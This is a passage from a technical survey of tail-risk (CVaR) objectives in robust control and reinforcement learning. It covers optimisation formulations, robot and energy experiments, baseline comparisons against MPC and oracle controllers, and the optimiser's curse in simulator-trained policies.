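The lowest value is 10.5, A's CVaR, and it occurs at η = 1, A's VaR. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the fraction of scenarios above η, divided by α. Raising η therefore lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of scenarios lie above it. All ten scenarios lie above any η below 1, but only one in ten lies above an η between 1 and 20. Since 10% is less than α, the total falls until η reaches 1 and rises after that.

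Several thresholds can tie. At α = 10%, every η from 1 to 20 gives a value of 20. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* that the smallest tied threshold is the VaR.

The planner can then choose η and the plan together. With N equally likely scenarios, it solves

minimise η + (u₁ + … + u_N)/(αN)

subject to u_i ≥ Z_i − η and u_i ≥ 0 for every scenario i

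where Z_i is the plan's cost in scenario i. The solver makes each u_i as small as it can, so u_i ends up equal to the excess in scenario i. If the Z_i are linear in the plan and so are its constraints, this is a linear program, and 200 scenarios add only 201 variables. If they are convex, the problem is convex. With nonlinear dynamics it is usually neither, and the solver may stop at a plan that is only locally best.

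### The same score as a worst case

The first section described CVaR as the highest mean cost that an adversary can produce by reweighting the scenarios. In symbols, if scenario i has probability p_i,

CVaR_α(Z) = max over q of q₁Z₁ + … + q_N Z_N, with 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and the q_i adding up to 1

This is the linear-programming dual of the problem above for a fixed plan, and each q_i is the multiplier on the constraint u_i ≥ Z_i − η. The adversary raises the probability of the worst scenario to its limit, then that of the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1.

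CVaR is therefore a worst-case score whose uncertainty set contains probability distributions instead of individual futures. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α the adversary's budget and note that the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an event with probability zero stays at zero. This means CVaR gives no protection against a future that the scenario generator can't produce, however small α is.

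### Mixing the mean and the tail

A planner that minimises only CVaR ignores how well a plan does in ordinary scenarios. A common compromise is

(1 − ω) · mean cost + ω · CVaR_α

where ω runs from 0 (only the mean matters) to 1 (only the tail matters).

The previous section described a battery that trades at a level x between 0 and 1 and earns x times an uncertain margin. Suppose the margin is 10 in nine of ten equally likely scenarios and −20 in the tenth. Worst-case scoring leaves the battery idle. The mean cost is −7x, and the CVaR at α = 20% is 5x, the average of a loss of 20x and a gain of 10x. The mixed objective is then (12ω − 7)x. The battery therefore trades at full power when ω is below 7/12 and sits idle when it is above, and the mathematics does not determine which ω to use.

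Lefringhausen and colleagues use a variant that takes the mean of the cost but the CVaR of a separate constraint value, which is positive when the plan breaks a safety limit. If that CVaR is zero or less, the probability of breaking the limit is at most α. They prove that raising ω never increases the best plan's tail risk or lowers its mean cost. This lets them tune ω by trial, raising it when a plan breaks the limit too often and lowering it when the plan is safer than necessary.

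### A controller that scores random plans

Many robot simulators include contact and friction, which standard solvers handle badly. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead tries random action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones.

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, combined MPPI with CVaR to make a simulated robot arm put a box into a slot. The slot left 8.75 millimetres of clearance on each side, but the camera's estimate of its position had a standard deviation of 12 millimetres. Each control step went like this:

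1. The controller updated its belief about the slot and drew 16 possible slot positions from it.
2. It made 64 candidate action sequences, each covering 0.6 seconds, by adding random noise to its previous plan.
3. It simulated every candidate with every slot position, which took 1,024 simulations, and recorded each one's cost and its smallest safety margin.
4. It scored each candidate by its mean cost, plus half the CVaR of its cost, plus a large penalty if the CVaR of the margin violation was positive.
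5. It averaged the candidates' noise, with exponentially more weight on low scores, added the result to its plan and applied the first action.

Apart from the safety penalty, the score in step 4 is the mixed objective with ω = 1/3, multiplied by 1.5.

| Controller | Successful insertions | Trials with outside contact | Highest contact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over worst 50% | 55% | 27% | 1,118 N |
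| CVaR over worst 10% | 73% | 0% | 0 N |
| CVaR over worst 5% | 82% | 0% | 0 N |
| Baseline using one best-guess slot position | 50% | 0% | 1 N |

Caution helped the robot finish the job because hitting the shelf usually ruined the insertion. But each controller had only 11 trials, so the success rates of 82% and 55% represent nine and six successes. No whole number of successes in 11 trials gives the baseline's 50%. The baseline left out both the CVaR terms and the range of slot positions, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Even the most cautious setting failed to insert two boxes, and each 50-millisecond step took about 1.2 seconds to compute.

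Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, ran a more informative test on a simulated mobile robot that had to pass through bottlenecks among moving obstacles. Their planner scored each velocity command by its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its risk, and a separate safety filter checked the chosen command before the robot executed it. The robot succeeded in all 60 trials. Replacing CVaR with the mean risk while keeping the filter led to one fewer success, a rate of 98.3%. Keeping CVaR but removing the filter cut the rate to 18.3%, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from the filter. On a public navigation benchmark, two standard planners succeeded in 96.7% and 93.3% of runs, compared with 80% for the best CVaR version.

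### When the controller doesn't know its own state

In a partially observable problem, the controller can't see the true state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Pariente and Indelman (2026) apply CVaR to this belief in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*. At each step, they replace the expected cost of an action with its average cost over the worst tenth of the belief. They then add up these values across steps and average over futures as usual. An existing planner can use this method without any other change.

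They modified two standard planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, and ran 500 episodes of each on four simulated tasks. In a pursuit game, some areas gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so a planner that maximises average reward gains nothing by avoiding these areas. Standard POMCPOW spent 4.03 steps per episode in them, and the CVaR version spent 0.04.

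In another task, the robot had to push an object to a goal along a route near an obstacle. The comparison included a nested form of CVaR, described below.

| Planner | CVaR-based score (lower is better) | Collisions per episode | Episodes reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFT-DPW, standard | 47.4 | 2.83 | 68% |
| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 76.8 | 3.60 | 59% |
| PFT-DPW, per-step CVaR | 21.0 | 1.78 | 27% |
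| POMCPOW, standard | 31.2 | 2.79 | 64% |
| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 22.7 | 2.18 | 71% |
| POMCPOW, per-step CVaR | 17.7 | 1.66 | 33% |

The per-step versions had roughly 40% fewer collisions than the standard planners but reached the goal at most about half as often, because they took detours or gave up the push. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α rather than a fault in the planner, and say that intermediate values trade off collision avoidance against completed pushes. That explanation is reasonable, but the score in the table is the one that the per-step planners minimise. Anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked them, even though they usually failed to deliver the object. The nested version of POMCPOW had fewer collisions than the standard one and finished more often, so not every gain in safety came from abandoning the task.

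### Ten samples out of 200

With 200 samples and α at 5%, the CVaR estimate is the average of the ten worst losses, and the other 190 only help locate where the tail begins. Suppose a plan has a loss of 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%. Its true CVaR at the 5% level is 20. In a sample of 200, each loss of 100 adds 10 to the estimate. About 13% of samples contain no such loss, so the estimate is 0 and the plan looks safe. About 14% contain four or more, so the estimate is at least twice the true value.

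Optimisation makes this worse. If a planner compares 20 plans like this one, and their disasters are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one looks perfectly safe. The planner will choose that plan, although it's as dangerous as the rest. This is a small case of proxy exploitation, with the estimated CVaR as the proxy and the true CVaR as the objective.

In the insertion experiment, Enwerem and colleagues simulated each candidate at 16 slot positions. Their most cautious setting averages the worst 5% of values, which is less than one value out of 16, so they round up to one. Each CVaR term in a candidate's score was therefore the worst value among its 16 simulations, and the 82% success rate is a result for the mean cost combined with sampled worst cases, not tail averages.

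One remedy, used by Lefringhausen and colleagues, is to test the chosen plan on scenarios the planner has never used and count how often the plan breaks its limit. If it never does in K new scenarios, the probability of a violation is at most δ, where (1 − δ)^K = β and β is the accepted chance that the test is misleading. For δ = 5% and β = one in a million, 270 scenarios are enough. The scenario approach in the previous section needed 953 for the same δ and β and a plan of ten numbers. The test needs fewer scenarios because it only checks one finished plan, which may fail, whereas the scenario approach gives its guarantee before the planner starts. The test also works for non-convex problems and yes-or-no decisions.

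A planner that retries until something passes would undermine the test, so they draw new scenarios for each attempt and divide β by the number of attempts allowed. Allowing ten attempts raises the requirement from 270 to 315 scenarios per attempt. The guarantee still assumes that the scenarios come from the right distribution, which in their case means the real system is a draw from their initial prior.

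### Learning only from failures

Reinforcement learning can also minimise tail risk. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy many times and adjusts it to make the actions in good runs more likely and those in bad runs less likely. The CVaR version uses only the worst fraction α of runs. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) collected 20 runs per update, so at α = 10% each update used only two of them.

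The method throws away most of its data, including every successful run. If the policy finds a good route by luck, that run isn't in the tail and has no effect on the update. Greenberg and colleagues named this "blindness to success" in 2022. The learning signal can also vanish. Each run in the tail counts in proportion to how far its return falls below the α-quantile, so if all the worst runs are equally bad, the update is zero. This can happen in a maze where each step loses a point and runs stop after 100 steps, because an untrained policy will often score exactly −100.

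Luo and Delage survey several remedies. Greenberg and colleagues sample dangerous scenarios more often, which requires control over the environment's randomness. Another method mixes the risk-averse policy with a risk-neutral one, and works when the two agree in most states. A third trains a network to predict whether a run will end up in the tail, and weights each step's reward by the prediction. Return capping, proposed by Mead and colleagues in 2025, treats every return above a cap as equal to the cap, so that good runs still count in training but the policy gains nothing by exceeding the cap. The right cap is the α-quantile of the best policy's returns, which is usually unknown in advance.

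Luo and Delage's own method adds a second gradient, based on the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. That average equals CVaR, so adding it to the objective doesn't change what is being optimised. But a VaR can be learned step by step from every run, including the good ones. In a maze with a short route through a square of random rewards and a longer safe route, training with the plain CVaR gradient didn't produce a reasonable policy. Return capping, which was given the correct cap, earned high returns but didn't choose the safe route in every training run. The combined method reliably chose the safe route. It also performed best on a lunar lander and an inverted pendulum, though Luo and Delage have not proved that the added update converges when it starts from an arbitrary policy.

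### Risk of the total, or risk at every step

Static CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of total costs. Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the last step, at each step taking the CVaR of the current cost plus the nested CVaR of the later steps.

Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and α is 20%. The mean total is 20, and the static CVaR is about 38. The nested CVaR is 100, because each step's CVaR is 10 and the ten add up, although a total of 100 happens only about once in ten million runs.

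The dual form explains the gap. In the static version, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most 5. In the nested version, it can multiply by up to 5 at every step, and over ten steps 5¹⁰ is just enough to make a roughly one-in-ten-million run certain. Pariente and Indelman note that error bounds for nested CVaR estimates also grow with each step, like (1/α) raised to the number of remaining steps. In their per-step method, 1/α enters only once, but that method doesn't control the tail of the total cost either.

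Static CVaR is closer to what people usually mean by a bad outcome, but it's harder to optimise because the best action depends on the costs so far as well as the present state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action depends only on the present state, because the Bellman recursion defines the value of a state as the cost now plus the average value of the next state.

For example, suppose the threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is fixed at 10 and the controller has one decision left, between A and B. If it has accumulated no cost so far, B can't take the total above 10, while A has an expected excess over 10 of 1, so B is better. If it has already accumulated a cost of 10, all further cost is excess. A then adds 2.9 on average and B adds 4, so A is better. A controller that minimises static CVaR can therefore become less cautious once a run has gone badly.

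### Two ways to restore the recursion

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level, α, to the state. The adversary divides its budget among the possible next states, which gives each one a new α. This approach is attractive because α always lies between 0 and 1. In 2023, however, Hau and colleagues found decision problems where the resulting algorithm returns the wrong policy.

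A small example shows how this can happen. Half of all days are easy and cost 2 whatever the controller does. On the other days it must choose A or B. With α at 50%, the static CVaR is 3.8 if it chooses A and 4 if it chooses B. The recursion gives about 3.27, which neither choice achieves. The recursion lets the controller switch from B to A as the adversary shifts probability towards the hard days, so neither choice faces its own worst reweighting. A real controller has to settle on one choice, and its risk is the expected cost under the worst reweighting for that choice.

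Godbout and Durand traced the failures to this kind of mismatch. They showed that the recursion can overestimate how good a policy is but never underestimate it, and gave the conditions under which it is exact. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy on this enlarged state is best for every starting risk level. A better algorithm can't fix that, so they advise training a separate policy for each risk level.

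The other approach, published by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott in 2011, adds the running total to the state. The controller can then act on how much of the threshold η has been used, and the Bellman recursion works again for any fixed η. An outer search finds the best η. However, this approach gives the controller no feedback until the end of a run, when it receives the amount by which the total exceeded η. The policy gradients above mostly leave the running total out, so they can miss the best policy.

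Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread this feedback over the run by charging each step for the excess it adds. With a threshold of 10 and costs of 8, 5 and 2, the older method charges 0, 0 and 5, and theirs charges 0, 3 and 2. The total is the same, so the best policy doesn't change. (Without discounting, return capping does the same accounting, but with a cap fixed in advance.)

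The change also fixes a mathematical problem with the older recursion, which is guaranteed to converge to the right answer only from a narrow class of starting guesses. Its only bounded solution is zero everywhere. The new recursion converges from any bounded starting guess. Muni and colleagues divide the running total into a finite grid and bound the resulting error. One training run covers every risk level because α affects only the choice of starting threshold. Godbout and Durand's result is consistent with this because it concerns a state that contains the risk level instead of the running total.

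## How are robust controllers used as baselines, and what do the comparisons show?

A learned policy's cost doesn't show how low the cost could have been, so researchers run another controller, often a model predictive one, on the same task and compare the two. The interpretation of the result depends on how much information about the future the other controller is given.

### An oracle, a nominal controller or a robust one

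An oracle controller plans with the disturbances that will occur. It can exist only in simulation, where its performance is an upper bound for any controller. A nominal controller, which plans with one best guess, is the minimum standard, because a learned policy that can't beat it has gained nothing from training. A robust or scenario-based controller is a fairer comparison when the future is uncertain because, like the learned policy, it has to act before the scenario is revealed.

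The optimality gap of a policy π is the difference between its score and the oracle's:

gap_ρ(π) = ρ(Z_π) − ρ(Z_oracle)

Here Z is the cost over the scenarios and ρ is any of the scores from the first section. Most papers use the mean for ρ, and many report the gap as a percentage of the oracle's score.

Policy A has a cost of 1 in nine of ten scenarios and 20 in the tenth, while policy B has a cost of 4 in all ten. If the oracle can pick the lower-cost policy in each scenario, it picks A nine times and B once.

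| Score | A | B | Oracle | A's gap | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.9 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

A is closer to the oracle on the mean, but B is closer on CVaR and the worst case, so switching from the mean to either tail score reverses the ranking. The oracle's cost is no higher than A's or B's in any scenario, and all three scores are monotonic, so the oracle's scores are lower bounds for both policies.

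Part of a gap may be impossible to close. A controller that has to choose between A and B without a forecast can't get a mean cost below 2.9. A reaches that limit but is still 1.6 above the oracle, which is more than the oracle's entire cost. That 1.6 is the value of knowing the future, so training can't remove it. A good scenario-based controller would show this, because its mean cost would also be 2.9.

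Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, compare a nominal controller with an oracle to decide whether reinforcement learning is worth trying. They simulate both controllers on the same disturbances and average 1 − (oracle's cost ÷ nominal controller's cost) over the runs. If this "knowledge advantage" is close to zero, knowing more about the system wouldn't help much, and they advise against training a policy. If it is large, they test whether the model's errors are noise or depend on the state and action, in which case a policy might learn them. This screening was up to 21 times faster than training a policy.

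Their average can hide a bad tail, though, because no run's ratio can exceed 100%, however high its cost. If A is the nominal controller, the knowledge advantage is 0 in nine scenarios and 80% in the tenth, so the average is 8%, but the oracle's mean cost is 55% lower than A's.

### Chemical processes

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) is a set of simulated chemical processes for comparing learned policies with an oracle. The oracle is a nonlinear MPC that receives the true, noise-free state and the exact future disturbances. Bloor and colleagues trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG, SAC and PPO, to keep each process at its target values. The table gives the normalised gap in median reward.

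| Process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystalliser | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four connected tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

Every algorithm has the smallest gap to the oracle on at least one process. But each had only one training run, with a single random seed and default settings, so some of the differences may be luck. The oracle is not a strict bound, because it plans over a limited horizon. For the crystalliser, it plans only two steps ahead in a 30-step episode, so a policy that planned further ahead could in principle beat it.

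The next test disturbed the reactor by changing the temperature of its inflow. DDPG and SAC had trained on temperatures between 330 and 370 kelvin. Over ten disturbances from that range, SAC had a mean gap of 76.6 and DDPG had 139.0. At 375 kelvin, just outside the range, SAC's gap was 525.1 and DDPG's was 408.3. SAC had learned to make strong corrections, which worked well on familiar disturbances but produced a large temperature spike on the unfamiliar one. Extending the test set from 370 to 375 kelvin can therefore change the better-scoring controller from SAC to DDPG.

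### Balancing poles and flying drones

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, compared learned policies with model-based controllers on simulated drones and a cart that balances a pole. One of their baselines, GP-MPC, is close to a robust controller. It uses data to correct its model, estimates how uncertain the correction is, and tightens its constraints accordingly. The researchers gave it a poor starting model, with parameters 150% too high.

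Before any training, GP-MPC performed about as well as PPO and SAC did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Once trained, PPO and SAC both matched it at balancing the pole, and PPO matched it at flying a drone along a set path. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the difference in data to GP-MPC's starting model, which was inaccurate but useful.

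They also tested the controllers under conditions they weren't designed for. A policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its actions coped well with noisy actions, but less well with a pole of the wrong length. Pole length seemed to affect the model-based controllers less than the learned policies. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to another, so a single "robustness" score can mislead.

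Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) left out the model-based controllers in their follow-up, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They compared PPO and SAC with two methods that train against adversaries, and added five shapes of disturbance to the observations, the actions or the physics. PPO and SAC did about as well as the adversarial methods. Adding noise during training usually made a policy worse, even when the test was noisy too.

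Their evaluation score barely separates bad outcomes from disastrous ones. It turns each step's cost c into a reward of e^(−c), which lies between 0 and 1, and averages the rewards. The same transformation turns costs of 1, 4 and 20 into rewards of 0.37, 0.02 and almost 0. A's two worst rewards then average 0.18 and B's average 0.02, so A has the better CVaR at the 20% level, even though its CVaR measured on cost was worse (10.5 against 4 for B). The worst-case ranking doesn't change because it depends only on the order of the outcomes, but a CVaR computed from a bounded reward loses most of the information about how large the worst costs were.

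*Robust Gymnasium*, by Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), is much larger. It has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment. In its main experiments, standard policies got worse quickly as noise increased, especially if they had trained without it. One method for safe reinforcement learning did better with disturbances than without them, the opposite of what Glossop and colleagues usually saw on the cart and pole. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR and worst-case performance as possible measures but usually report performance in the original environment. They compare learned policies only with one another, so their results can't show whether any of these policies is more robust than a controller designed for robustness.

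### Batteries and microgrids

Harris, in *Risk-Sensitive Microgrid Management Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained PPO on a mixture of its usual objective and CVaR. The policy ran a battery for a house in Austin, Texas, that had solar panels but could not sell power back to the grid. The oracle MPC received the true demand and sunshine for the next 24 hours. Harris tested each controller on 60 days held out from training, using ten random seeds. The table shows daily costs in dollars with 95% confidence intervals, and the gaps calculated from those costs.

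| Controller | Mean cost | Gap | CVaR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle MPC | 20.14 ± 0.78 | | 24.38 ± 0.85 | |
| PPO with CVaR | 21.67 ± 0.94 | 7.6% | 26.45 ± 1.03 | 8.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 22.05 ± 0.95 | 9.5% | 28.15 ± 1.12 | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule | 24.92 ± 0.84 | 23.7% | 30.48 ± 0.97 | 25.0% |

Training with CVaR closed about 45% of ordinary PPO's gap on the tail and 20% of its gap on the mean, which is roughly what a tail-risk objective should do. The oracle did better than the policy on both cost and CVaR, as Harris acknowledges in the conclusion, although Harris writes elsewhere that the policy significantly outperformed every baseline on both.

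At the stated level of α = 0.1, the paper's formula for CVaR averages the worst 90% of days, but its text describes a tail. The reported numbers fit only the worst 10%. If they covered the worst 90%, the remaining 10% of days would need an average cost of about minus 21 dollars, which is impossible for a house that can't sell power.

Harris's other baselines either follow a simple rule or use perfect forecasts. None is an MPC that uses an ordinary forecast or plans over scenarios. The study shows that adding CVaR improved PPO, but without such a baseline it doesn't show that a learned policy handles tail risk better than a scenario-based controller with the same information.

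In *Should we use model-free or model-based control?*, El Hajj Chehade, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran the same MPC twice on a battery problem, once with exact future prices and demand and once with a neural network's forecast. Its cost matched the best possible with exact data but was 13.1% higher with the forecast, so the forecast caused the whole gap. PPO's cost was 7.4% above the best possible, and a simple rule based on the average price was 14.8% above it. PPO needed three million data points, compared with three thousand for the forecaster, but made its decisions six times faster.

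They repeated the test on a second building, where demand changed between the training and test data. The gaps were 2.6% for PPO and 4.4% for the MPC. They conclude that PPO is robust to changes in demand and that the change magnified the MPC's forecasting errors.

The results don't support that conclusion. Their cost formula treats the building's demand as a fixed purchase that the battery can't alter, and no constraint connects the two. The best charging plan therefore depends only on prices, and a change in demand can hurt the MPC only by making its price forecast less accurate. The percentages also depend on the size of the whole electricity bill. The MPC achieved 70% of the savings that a perfectly run battery would have made in the first building and 73% in the second, where demand had changed. PPO achieved 83% and 84%, so neither did worse in the second building.

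*Optimal Energy Scheduling for Battery and Hydrogen Storage Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zebenholzer, Kasper and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned policy, PPO, with an MPC and a fixed rule. The aim was to use a battery and a hydrogen tank to exchange as little power with the grid as possible. The MPC had a forecast and left 32.4% of the mismatch between supply and demand to the grid. PPO saw only present conditions and left 36.8%, while the fixed rule left 41.8%. Zebenholzer and colleagues think the missing forecast held PPO back, and they propose a study in which both PPO and the MPC have one. The results come from a single summer week.

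Speed can be the main reason for replacing an MPC. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control with Applications to Microgrids* (2024) used learning to approximate the decisions of an MPC from 3,000 random starting states. The average cost gap was under 1%, and the slowest decision took between a sixteenth and an eighth of the time. But some of the resulting problems had no feasible solution, which the average does not show.

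### Few of the baselines are robust

None of these energy studies compares a learned policy with a robust or scenario-based MPC. In the robot studies, the closest controller to one is GP-MPC. Bruneel and colleagues trained a value function to estimate the future cost of each decision, then used it to build scenario trees for an ordinary solver. These trees beat standard ones even when a policy that simply followed the value function did poorly. This suggests that planning over scenarios can make up for some errors in what a network has learned, although their controller minimises the mean cost and not a tail score.

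A weak baseline can make a learned controller look much better than it is. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) compared an MPC that had a learned final cost with one whose final cost was zero. Both used the same model, horizon and constraints, and faced the same disturbances. The learned version reduced the error score by 77–86% across five seeds. But an MPC with a short horizon and no final cost does not account for anything that happens after its plan ends. The improvement shows that having a final cost is valuable, and engineers can often calculate one without learning.

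The result of a comparison also depends on which robust controller is the baseline. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) compared two robust controllers for engine combustion. One was a tube MPC with a fixed feedback gain. The other optimised its feedback and guarded against a set of probability distributions. When both satisfied their constraints, the second had better average performance and lower variance. A learned policy whose results fell between the two would beat one robust baseline and lose to the other.

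### What a fair comparison needs

These studies suggest several conditions for a fair comparison:

- Both controllers receive the same measurements and forecasts. An oracle is useful as a bound, but losing to it isn't a failure.
- The MPC's model is about as good as the simulator in which the policy trained. Zebenholzer and colleagues replaced all the nonlinear equations with straight-line pieces for the MPC, while PPO trained on the full simulation.
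- Someone has tuned both controllers with similar effort. Default settings can handicap a learned policy as much as a short horizon handicaps an MPC.
- Both controllers meet the same deadline for each decision. Yuan and colleagues ran GP-MPC less often to save computing time, and suspect that this made it more vulnerable to noisy actions.
- The test scenarios are new to the policy, to the MPC's forecaster and to anyone choosing the settings. Some should come from outside the range used in training.
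- The results show the spread over training seeds separately from the spread over scenarios.
- Tail scores have confidence intervals, and there are enough scenarios to make the intervals meaningful.

The last two conditions are easy to confuse. Harris used ten seeds but tested them all on the same 60 days. The worst tenth is six days, and probably much the same six for each seed. Running more seeds would improve the estimate of how much training varies, but it wouldn't add any new bad days.

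A small test can also reverse the ranking of policies A and B. With five test scenarios, there's a 59% chance that A's bad scenario never appears and A looks better in every way. With 25, that chance falls to 7%, but there's a 24% chance that the bad scenario appears often enough to make B look better on the mean. A typical 95% confidence interval for the difference in their means excludes zero only after about 100 scenarios, and a disaster rarer than one in ten would require more.

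### When the baseline has the same proxy

An MPC baseline usually optimises the same proxy as the learned policy. In *PC-Gym*, for example, the oracle's cost and the policies' reward have identical weights. Policy C, which exploits a missing cost term, has a measured cost of 0.5 in every scenario. If the oracle could choose C, it would do so every time. The other policies would then be judged against the exploit, with gaps in mean cost of 2.4 for A and 3.5 for B, while C's gap would be zero on every score.

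In the New England battery simulation from the first section, the controller that ignored battery wear had perfect price forecasts, so it was an oracle for trading revenue. The controller with a detailed price on wear fell more than 50% short of the oracle's trading revenue, but after counting wear, it made a profit and the oracle made a loss.

Some baselines use a scoring rule close to the benchmark's. nuPlan is a benchmark that tests driving software on recorded city traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) introduced a planner for it called PDM-Closed. The planner combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 candidate paths, and assumes that other road users keep their present speed and direction. It simulates each candidate, scores it with a formula close to nuPlan's, and follows the one with the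 highest score. An extended version with a learned component won that year's nuPlan competition.

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored about 92 out of 100 when it drove in nuPlan's simulator, but only 42 on nuPlan's other test, which compares a planned path with what a human driver did. A learned planner from the same paper scored 86 on that comparison and only about 50 in the simulator. These results are good evidence that similarity to human driving is a poor measure of driving ability. They are weaker evidence that simple rules drive better than learned policies, because PDM-Closed could choose its path by nearly the same formula that determined its simulator score, while the learned planner had trained to imitate people.

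Later benchmarks changed the scenarios more than the formula. Jie Cheng and colleagues made a hard test set by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 with the lowest scores in each type. When other traffic followed its recorded path, PDM-Closed scored about 90 on random scenarios but 65 on the hard set, where the team's learned planner scored 73. When the other cars could react, PDM-Closed scored higher than the learned planner on the hard set. The hard set is close to the worst fifth of scenarios for PDM-Closed, so PDM-Closed's score there is roughly its CVaR at the 20% level. Any other planner's score is an average over the scenarios that were difficult for PDM-Closed, not over that planner's own worst scenarios.

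In 2024, Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues released interPlan, which adds unusual situations such as obstacles that block the lane. PDM-Closed follows its lane and can't plan a lane change, a weakness that nuPlan's mostly ordinary traffic had seldom exposed. The learned planners they tested couldn't drive these scenarios safely either. A third benchmark, NAVSIM, adopted PDM-Closed's scoring formula as its main measure. Planners trained to score well on it can therefore adopt any behaviour the formula doesn't penalise.

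### What a gap can reveal about exploitation

When a learned policy beats a robust baseline, the way its gains are spread across scenarios can suggest why. Compared with baseline B, policy A saves 3 in nine scenarios and loses 16 in the tenth, as one would expect from a policy that takes more risk. Policy C saves 3.5 in every scenario. An even gain like this is a reason to examine what the policy is doing, because it may come from proxy exploitation or from a baseline that is badly tuned or too cautious everywhere.

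Beating an oracle is more suspicious, because it should be impossible. Either the oracle isn't a bound on performance, as in *PC-Gym*, where its horizon is short, or the policy has broken a constraint, or the policy exploits a difference between the oracle's model and the simulator.

A small gap is much less informative when both controllers optimize the same proxy, since both may have found the same exploit. They may also behave quite differently in ways the proxy doesn't measure. On the extraction column in *PC-Gym*, SAC's gap was only 0.002, but SAC varied the gas flow while the oracle kept it constant. The cost function did not penalize control changes or gas use. If either is expensive in a real plant, SAC may be a much worse controller than the oracle despite the small gap.

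It therefore helps to measure something that neither controller's score includes. Bloor and colleagues did this in another test on the reactor, whose temperature was supposed to stay between 321 and 327 kelvin. They trained one DDPG policy only to keep the chemical concentration on target, and another with an added penalty for leaving the temperature range. The first had a violation rate of 7.27%, the second 0.03%, and the oracle, which was given the limits as constraints, zero. (They define the rate as a share of episodes, but the figures match 218 and 1 out of 3,000 time steps.) The first policy broke the limits because doing so helped it hit its target, so a comparison based only on concentration would have counted this in its favour.

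## Does robustness to model error stop a policy from exploiting its simulator?

Training a policy in a simulator compares a huge number of candidate policies by their simulated scores. If some of those scores are wrong, the search favours policies whose scores are too high. Robust training can prevent this for some kinds of simulator error but not others.

### The optimiser's curse

If a thousand policies are equally good and the estimate of each one's value has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the highest estimate will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which occurs even though each estimate is unbiased before the selection.

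For n candidates, the expected overestimate is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution. This is a special case of a formula in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The result is 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. Policies from the same training run resemble one another, and their errors probably do too, so a million of them count as far fewer than a million independent candidates.

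The optimizer's curse is weaker when the candidates' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) uses three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
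| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had understated the problem because of a simulation error. It gave an overestimate of 0.22 for a gap of 1.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. If the true values vary across candidates with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the best guess for each candidate keeps only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its estimated distance from the average. For the thousand equal policies, τ is zero, so the winner's whole lead disappears. If every error has the same variance, this correction changes the estimates but not the ranking. If some candidates are more uncertain, their estimates shrink further, and a candidate with a lower but more certain initial estimate may rank first. Robust scores shift the ranking in a similar direction, because they penalise plans whose results depend heavily on what the model leaves uncertain.

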